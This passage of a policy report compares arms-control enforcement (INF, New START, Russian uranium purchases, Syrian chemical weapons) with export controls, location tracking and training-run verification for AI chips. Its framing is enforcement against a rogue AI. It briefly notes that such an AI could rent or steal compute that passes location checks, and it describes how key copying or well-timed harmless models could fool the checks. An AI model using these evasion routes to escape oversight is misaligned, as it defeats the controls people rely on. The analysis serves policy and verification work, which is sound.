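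Force also destroyed information. Inspectors had been inside Fordow on 10 June 2025 and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, and they knew what the machines were doing and how much uranium was there. Three days later they knew neither, and they may never regain some of that knowledge. If inspectors eventually recover 300 kg of the 440.9 kg from the rubble, they may be unable to tell whether the other 141 kg, enough for more than three bombs, was lost in an explosion or hidden beforehand. On the day the bombing began, Iran's foreign minister had written that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, so it is a realistic possibility that Iran hid some of it. Grossi has said that the first task on returning would be to check whether the seals are intact and whether anything is missing.

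The bombing caused only part of the loss of monitoring. Iran had ended the closest monitoring four years earlier, and it later chose to keep inspectors out. But inspectors were still in the enrichment plants until the week of the attack, and the planners of the attack must have expected it to end that access.

It is still unknown whether the strikes will prevent an Iranian bomb, and the closest precedent is discouraging. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, at Tuwaitha, in June 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's work had lacked direction until then, and that the attack led Saddam to commit far more people and money to a secret programme. Others reply that the reactor would eventually have given him plutonium, so the attack still delayed an Iraqi bomb. Either way, Iraq spent the next decade building sites that inspectors discovered only after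 the Gulf War. Iran is in a much stronger position than Iraq was in 1981, with trained staff, working centrifuge designs and probably several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

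## Inspecting missiles, buying uranium and removing chemical weapons

The strikes on Iran were meant to take a dangerous capability from a government that would not give it up. Other governments have given up weapons or bomb material by agreement. From 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. From 1993 the United States bought Russian bomb uranium and used it as fuel in power stations. In 2013 Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons to avoid American air strikes, but it declared and surrendered only some of them and hid others.

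### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Destroying the missiles was a form of absorbing, but both countries kept their missile factories and longer-range missiles, so enforcing the ban then depended on monitoring.

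To begin monitoring, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, its launchers and the sites that held them, and updated the list every six months. Inspectors then checked the lists. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, then 15, and later 10. A team gave at least 16 hours' notice but named the site only after it had landed. The host then had one hour to stop anything large enough to hold a banned missile from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the team there.

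These inspections covered only sites on the list. American officials had first proposed inspections anywhere, but backed away when the Soviet side seemed ready to agree, because they did not want Soviet inspectors in sensitive American plants.

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile with a similar-looking first stage. Satellite images could not show which missile was inside a closed canister, so the treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant and watch its gate around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made motors for a banned American missile. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, and a dispute over how many inspections to allow each year had helped to prevent a complete nuclear test ban in 1963.

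The inspectors at Votkinsk measured every vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20 stage. They could have up to eight canisters opened each year, and from 1990 they used an X-ray machine to measure the missiles inside. They did not need to enter the factory, which protected its secrets. Even so, Soviet officials feared that the X-rays would reveal too much about the SS-25. In March 1990 the plant shipped three missiles without a scan before diplomats settled the dispute.

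Watching a factory's gate makes D very short in the condition for monitoring, D + R < B, because inspectors can catch a banned missile on the day it leaves. The method works best for large objects that come from a few known factories. AI chips also come from a few known factories, but they are far easier to carry out unseen, which is a problem for proposals to watch chip plants in the same way.

The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, although Americans stayed at Votkinsk under another treaty until 2009. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which was not made at Votkinsk. According to American intelligence, Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some kinds of missile, and at shorter range from a mobile launcher, so neither test looked like a violation by itself. Russia denied that the missile's range broke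 the limit. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 and said Russia had by then deployed several battalions of the missile. American intelligence had detected the missile without inspectors, but Russia kept it despite five years of complaints.

### Counting warheads under New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* describes a system that allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage and repair sites. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile. The host opened the missile's nose and covered the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted them.

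Checking a few missiles each year can deter a large violation, which is enough when small violations aren't dangerous. Suppose a country secretly adds warheads to a tenth of its missiles. If inspectors check ten missiles at random each year, they have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one with extra warheads in the first year, and 88 percent over two years. If only one or two missiles carried extra warheads, the inspectors would probably miss them, but this would hardly matter between countries with thousands of warheads.

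The two sides had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when the pandemic stopped them. Russia blocked their return in August 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023, though it promised to keep to the limits. *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) describes this as an attempt to use the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine. The United States stopped sharing its own data in response. The State Department later reported that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during 2024, but said the department lacked the information to be sure. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but not the warheads inside a missile.

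One critic quoted by RFE/RL argued that the United States should not have observed the limits without demanding the return of inspections. Making that demand might have put more pressure on Moscow, but it might also have ended the limits three years early, when neither side appears to have been building far beyond them.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in place, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026) reports that President Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated". The Council on Foreign Relations was somewhat optimistic because of reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking. But in late September, *Kremlin Says US-Russia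 Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) quoted a Kremlin spokesman who was still waiting for negotiations to begin.

Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. China has little reason to accept limits soon, because its arsenal is much smaller. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

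New START also left a quick way to exceed its limits, because it did not cover warheads in storage. RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) puts these at roughly 3,500. Either country could begin a build-up by loading stored warheads onto missiles it already has.

### Buying bomb uranium

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia inherited hundreds of tonnes of highly enriched uranium and had little money to guard it or pay the people who worked with it. That October Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in the *New York Times* that the United States buy the uranium for reactor fuel. In February 1993 the two governments agreed that Russia would sell 500 tonnes over 20 years, enough for about 20,000 warheads at 25 kg each. The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013.

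Russia diluted the uranium before shipping it. Diluting 1 kg from 90 percent uranium-235 to 4.4 percent, a typical level for power stations, takes about 29.5 kg of uranium at 1.5 percent, so 500 tonnes becomes roughly 15,000 tonnes of reactor fuel. The Russian plants used specially prepared 1.5 percent material instead of natural uranium, which is cheaper and contains 0.7 percent, because bomb uranium contains too much of another isotope, uranium-234, and the prepared material kept it within commercial limits.

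| Step | How the other side checked it |
| --- | --- |
| Russian workers cut weapon parts into metal shavings and burned them to an oxide | American monitors measured the enrichment through closed containers |
| They turned the oxide into a gas | Monitors checked containers, seals and records |
| They mixed this gas with a weaker one where two pipes joined | Instruments measured flow and enrichment in both pipes and in the pipe carrying the mixture |
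| American companies made the product into fuel | Russian monitors could check that it stayed in peaceful use |

Americans could make up to 24 monitoring visits a year to the Russian plants and kept an office at one of them. They never saw a warhead taken apart, because Russia would not reveal its designs. They could confirm that weapons-grade uranium had gone into the pipe and reactor fuel had come out, but not that the uranium came from a particular weapon. This was enough for the main purpose, since diluting the uranium reduced the amount available for bombs, wherever it had been stored.

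The two sides expected the deal to be worth about $12 billion, and Russian officials later said their country had earned about $17 billion from it. At the higher figure, Russia earned about $850,000 for the uranium in an average warhead. Most of this money came from power companies rather than the American government, whose agent, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), sold them the fuel. For years, the fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity. Russia earned foreign currency from material it no longer needed and kept its nuclear workers employed.

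The commercial arrangement also caused trouble. The US government privatised USEC in 1998, so a company with its own enrichment business was in charge of importing a competitor's product. USEC paid Russia only for the enrichment work in the fuel, and Russia had to find buyers for the natural uranium component. American trade restrictions and low prices made this difficult, and Russia held up deliveries. Congress provided $325 million to buy some of that uranium, and the two governments settled the dispute in 1999.

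Independent researchers estimate that Russia still has about 680 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The purchase did not meet the condition for absorbing, U < V, because it left Russia with far more than it would need for a violation. What remained was also enough for thieves, so Russia still had to guard it. But the deal reduced how much they could steal and made it harder for Russia to rebuild its Cold War arsenal. In 2013 Russia chose not to extend the deal. By then its economy was healthier and it had a good market for its ordinary enrichment services.

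A large buyer can also encourage people to make more of what it wants to remove. This was a small risk with Russia, which had already stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons. Anyone trying to buy up AI chips would bid against other customers while factories kept making new ones every month, and higher prices would give manufacturers a reason to expand.

### Syria's declared stock

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States prepared air strikes against Bashar al-Assad's government. To avert them, and under American and Russian pressure, Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons and join the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty that bans them.

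Absorbing Syria's declared stock of chemicals was a considerable success. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes, and Danish and Norwegian ships removed almost all of it from the port of Latakia by June 2014, during the civil war. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea, and plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States destroyed the rest. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the removed chemicals and all 27 production facilities Syria had declared were destroyed.

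On 24 March 2017 a Syrian air force jet dropped a sarin bomb on Ltamenah, in the north of the country, affecting at least 16 people, according to the OPCW findings quoted in al-bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* (2020). Sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun on 4 April. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes that the government had either kept some of its sarin or made more.

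The amount Syria needed for a violation, V, was a single bomb. If it had hidden chemicals equal to 1 percent of what it declared, it would have kept 13 tonnes, enough to fill dozens of bombs of a few hundred kilograms each. An enforcer that removed 99 percent of the stock would therefore still have failed. Removing 1,300 tonnes probably prevented some larger attacks, though nobody can say how many attacks Assad would have ordered with his full stock. It also kept that material from the armed groups who later overran parts of the country.

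Bashar al-Assad's forces also used chlorine, most notoriously at Douma in April 2018. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical used to purify water, so no agreement could sensibly have removed all of it from Syria. General-purpose AI chips present the same problem because they also have many ordinary uses.

Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014 and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues. The response was slower than the detection and mostly weak. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after Khan Shaykhun, and struck again with Britain and France after Douma. Russia repeatedly used its Security Council veto to protect Syria. The OPCW did not publish its finding on Ltamenah until April 2020. It then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria failed to do so, and the OPCW suspended its voting rights in April 2021.

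### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved. By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment they were still analysing.

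The United Nations (2026) disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the munitions were aerial bombs of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and some were rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, counts more than 70 munitions and adds that the teams recovered ingredients for sarin. He runs the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a campaigning group, and calls Syria's 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. The find makes it more likely that the sarin used in 2017 came from a hidden stock, though it does not rule out new production.

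Syria's new government has helped inspectors far more than Assad's did. By June it had supported 32 inspection visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had confirmed destroyed since 2014, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*. In November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to the state news agency article *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

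The OPCW has rewarded this cooperation by restoring Syria's rights. Syria originally had to complete every measure demanded in 2020 before regaining them. In November 2025, member states allowed the OPCW's council to restore the rights after partial progress, and Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the council did so the following July.

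The inspectors may never complete the inventory. In January 2026 they went to examine 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo and found them gone. A local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). After Assad fell, Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites to keep the weapons from what its foreign minister called radicals. The strikes may have destroyed weapons, but, as in Iran, they also made it harder to establish what had been there. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff that he did not expect a declaration ever to be 100 percent accurate (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). He cited the air strikes and the regional war, which forced inspectors to leave for several weeks in March.

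### Why the owner hands it over

Russia had more reason than Syria to be honest about what it held. Russia was paid for each tonne it delivered, so it lost a sale if it hid surplus uranium, and instruments on the pipes prevented it from passing off weaker material as bomb uranium. Once Assad had declared enough to avert the air strikes, he gained nothing by declaring more. A threat gives the owner a reason to surrender whatever the enforcer already knows about and to hide the rest. Libya, after years of sanctions, also declared only some of its chemical weapons in 2004. After Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011, the new government declared more that he had hidden.

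But a willing seller sells only what it can spare. Russia sold uranium from warheads it no longer wanted and kept enough uranium for thousands more. Coercion can remove weapons that the owner values, as it did in Syria, where money alone probably would not have persuaded a government fighting for survival. Coercion works only while the threat is credible, and the enforcer also needs inspectors with the right to search undeclared sites. In Syria, inspectors could make little use of that right until the government changed.

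An enforcer trying to absorb AI chips could use both methods. If it paid a fair price, companies with surplus chips would have a reason to declare them, and it could then focus its searches on those that had not sold. It would still have to find almost every chip, because in the earlier example of a world with one million chips, about 1,600 (0.16 percent) were enough for the forbidden training run. By comparison, Russia kept more than half of its highly enriched uranium, and after 13 years nobody knows what share of Syria's chemical weapons the 1,300 tonnes represented.

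## Export controls and tracking of AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips from reaching China, whereas the uranium purchase and the Syrian operation removed material that already existed. The United States can attempt these controls because a few companies, nearly all in allied countries or Taiwan, control the steps needed to make the chips. Denying China access to them is a form of absorbing. Chinese companies have still gained substantial access to the chips, through smuggling and by renting them from data centres abroad, so officials and Nvidia are now adding monitoring.

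### A supply chain with few suppliers

Nvidia designs chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them by printing circuits on silicon wafers. For the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough for the processor. Three companies make nearly all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory on one base, a step called advanced packaging. Packaging and memory have both struggled to keep up with demand, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

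American export rules reach factories abroad because the United States claims authority over many foreign goods made with its technology, which all advanced chip plants use. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. The October 2022 rules restricted AI chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and a year later officials restricted those too. In December 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment to the controls through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).

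Two months earlier, news reports had revealed that TSMC had unknowingly made processors for Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, through another customer. Since January 2025, chip factories have had to presume that an advanced processor falls under the controls unless its designer is approved or other evidence shows that it does not.

China can still buy ASML's older machines, and its factories use them to make AI chips, though more slowly and with more waste. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that China will provide about 20 percent of ASML's revenue this year.

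### The rules in December 2026

| Transaction | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others above the H200's class, to China | BIS presumes it will refuse |
| H200-class chips to China | BIS decides case by case, with conditions |
| Advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries | BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers |
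| Advanced chips for any data centre that provides significant compute to Chinese companies | Licence needed |

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, made the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, available to China. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must screen remote users, and the exporter must list those who are based in China or seven other places, or whose owners are. The US government takes 25 percent of the proceeds. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.

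That cap protects an American lead but does little to limit what China can build. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s at home, it could send 500,000 to China, about 300 times the 1,600 chips enough for the forbidden training run in the earlier example. Faisal reports that, in practice, Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence.

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting one in Malaysia. BIS tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

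"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 760 chips would take about 380 days to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. BIS counts linked data centres as one. But Ansari points out that a customer refused by one cloud provider can split its work among several, and three unconnected providers just under the threshold could together supply more than 2,200 chips. Training one model across them would be possible, but slower and more awkward.

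The rule also depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. BIS expects them to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Front companies set up to pass such checks are a familiar problem in banking, and there is no obvious reason why cloud providers would be better at spotting them.

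### How many chips got through

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described to Tavenner how researchers model chip smuggling. Indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those schemes give a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have built statistical models to estimate the total, including chips from undetected schemes. Suppose the known schemes moved 50,000 chips. The total would be 100,000 if half of all smuggled chips go undetected, and 500,000 if 90 percent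 do. In 2025, CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Even if the 450,000 figure is ten times too high, smugglers moved about 28 times as many chips as the forbidden run in the example required. Denial has therefore failed under the condition for absorbing, U < V, unless the chips are scattered among so many buyers that nobody can assemble enough of them. The US government has a less demanding aim, which is to keep China's AI industry behind its own. Controls that let some chips through can still serve that aim, because smuggled chips cost more, arrive late and come without the manufacturer's support.

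Prosecutions show how chips are smuggled. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. They allege that the group set out thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors after the real ones had gone.

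The slowest case may be the most important. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026), and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In mid-November 2026 the Justice Department was still promising to prosecute any crimes that "may have occurred". Two weeks later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). If someone used diverted chips for a dangerous training run, a response that took two years would come far too late.

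BIS has few people for this work, and a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report on more than 8,000 chips that reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some risky shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A device in the packaging can expose a smuggling route, but it can't track the chips after someone unpacks the server.

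### Locating a chip by signal delay

A more lasting method is to make the chip itself answer. A trusted server sends it a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The signature identifies the chip, and the time taken limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

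Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, so if a chip's answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the query is sent, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in ordinary optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. A cautious enforcer would still use 1,500 km, because a smuggler might send part of the signal by radio, which travels through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

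Whether 1,500 km is good enough depends on where the server is. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds can't be in China. Bangkok is only about 800 km from the Chinese border. Assuming signals travel at the speed of light, a server there would need an answer within about 5 milliseconds to rule China out, and an honest operator whose data centre has a slow connection might fail.

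A quick answer proves that the chip is nearby, because a smuggler can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive early. A slow answer might come from a chip in China or from a nearby chip on a congested network. The owner therefore has to prove where the chip is, and BIS would have to treat any chip that fails to answer quickly as a lead to investigate. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds the method harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise. It judges that a software-only version would be feasible and relatively cheap, and recommends a central registry of chips to go with it.

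The secret key is the weak point. If a smuggler can copy it out of the chip, an ordinary computer in Singapore can respond as if it were a chip in Shenzhen. A smuggler can also keep the chip offline. BIS would then learn that the chip was missing, which is more than it usually learns now, but not where it had gone.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Finding out what the chip is computing also requires other kinds of checks. These gaps matter for rogue AI because an AI that rents or steals time in an approved data centre would pass every location check. OpenAI's agents of July 2026 would also have passed, because their chips were where they were supposed to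 be.

### What CSET found about costs

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of location check in CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips*. Inspectors could visit the chips, view them by video or have owners send them in. Companies could use inventory software or an automatic method such as GPS or signal delay. The researchers assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and signal delay met all four criteria.

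They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Visits never found more than signal delay, because inspectors must travel to every site, while a server can query thousands of chips automatically. CSET still wants visits as a supplement, particularly to follow up on suspicious responses. The Super Micro indictment suggests that inspectors should check that servers work, not just count boxes.

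Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money evading them, but he says nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter. His case for the checks is still fairly strong, because BIS now depends largely on tips, trade records and occasional visits, and a list of chips that have stopped responding to the checks would help it decide where to look. The list would shorten D, the time to detect a violation, but would not change R, the time to respond.

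### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make such checks compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would oblige the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The department would choose the mechanism from several options, including signal-delay checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site.

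The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in an earlier draft. Within the same year, it would have to write a rule requiring companies to report any sign of tampering and any chips whose location they could not confirm. It would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. Stronger protection might therefore arrive four years after enactment, when buyers would have replaced many of today's chips. The law would largely not affect chips already smuggled into China.

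Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, also objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who knows when auditors are coming can bring the chips back for the day. She is right that the timing matters, which is why missile inspectors under the INF Treaty gave little warning. The Commerce Department could require short-notice audits for chips too, but the bill would not oblige it to.

As of 4 December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the day before to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Faisal, he was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Two other bills would be attached with it. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The MATCH Act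 would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more chipmaking equipment, giving them 150 days to align their rules, and would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China.

### Whether the industry can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and a cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so and had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when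 asked to confirm his account.

Nvidia's later conduct at least partly supports him. On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, the company said it would require specialist cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. This requirement is hard to reconcile with any claim by Nvidia that such a tool can't be built.

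The association could still be right about determined smugglers. Software that works for a cloud company with a reputation to protect may fail against an owner who tampers with it. Nvidia had earlier declined to tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Nobody has published a test of location checks on a large number of chips whose owners were trying to cheat.

### Surveillance and remote shutdown

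A signal-delay check can reveal very little, since the server needs only the chip's identity and the time of its answer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the method protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. That may be true of a single check, but a registry of every chip would also show how much computing power each company owned, where it was kept and how fast it was growing. Competitors would pay for this information, and so would a foreign military, much as Iran's declarations were useful to anyone planning to bomb its nuclear sites. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence raises a further concern because it also monitors how the chips perform, and Nvidia sells to many companies that compete with one another.

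Remote control of chips would give the enforcer much more power. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that existing methods can restrict where a chip works as well as report where it is. Foster plans a 2027 bill that would require advanced chips to have a verified licence before they could connect. This would bring monitoring close to absorbing, because whoever issued the licences could stop other people from using chips they had paid for. It could reduce R from years to minutes, which is what enforcement against a rogue AI would need.

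A government that can shut down chips remotely could use that power in a trade dispute with an ally, and an attacker who stole the licensing keys could shut down hospitals and banks along with data centres. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in the H20, a chip it had designed for China. Nvidia denied that any of its chips contained a "kill switch" and argued that building one in would help hackers. The worries about government misuse and hacking are both reasonable, but the Chip Security Act, as quoted by Rehman, does not require remote shutdown.

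### Lost sales and rival suppliers

Faisal reports that Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Beijing has attacked the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Opponents have long argued that the controls also create competitors, because Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips must buy Chinese ones, which funds better designs.

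Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that H200 sales help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term without changing China's drive to replace American technology. China seems to want its own supply whether or not it can buy from Nvidia, so export controls probably speed up a policy it would have followed anyway.

Tracking could reduce the commercial damage from export controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that BIS could approve more exports to places such as Malaysia if it could check where the chips stayed. Buyers might avoid chips that report their location to the US government, but they would need alternatives of similar quality, and few exist now. The most likely supplier is Huawei, whose chips would have no American location check and whose sales BIS could not refuse.

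## Verifying what data centres do

Location checks show where chips are, but enforcing a limit on training requires knowing what the chips in known data centres have computed. It also requires some assurance that nobody is running a large data centre in secret. Most of the methods researchers have proposed for checking these things are forms of monitoring, because the chips stay with their owners. Few of the technical tools have got beyond a design or a small experiment.

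### Matching chips to training records

Much of this work builds on Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model from 2022. Shavit's scheme would let inspectors find out whether a chip owner had secretly trained a model above an agreed size. It has five steps:

1. Governments track AI chips from the factory and keep a directory of who owns each one.
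2. At random moments, each chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the part of the model in its memory. The developer stores this snapshot, and the chip keeps a hash of it, a short fingerprint that other data would almost never match.
3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way, and gives the inspectors hashes of the record.
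4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. The developer identifies the training record behind each snapshot. Inspectors rerun a few short stretches of that training and check that they get nearly the same result.

The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next snapshot was due could briefly load a harmless model. A snapshot holds only a fragment of a model, so it reveals little by itself. But the fragment contains millions of numbers, which the training data and settings determine almost exactly. Shavit thinks it would probably be very hard to invent a different training record that leads to the same numbers. If the record is genuine, inspectors can work out how much compute the run used and whether it broke the rule.

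Companies would not want to hand over their data and models, so the rerun would happen on a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The inspectors would learn only whether the record passed. A developer who refused to cooperate would look guilty, as in a financial audit.

### How many chips to check

If a share f of the chips took part in a violation and inspectors check n chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of those chips is

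1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips took part in a violation, each check would have a 99 percent chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So 300 checks find the violation about 95 percent of the time, and 600 find it 99.8 percent of the time.

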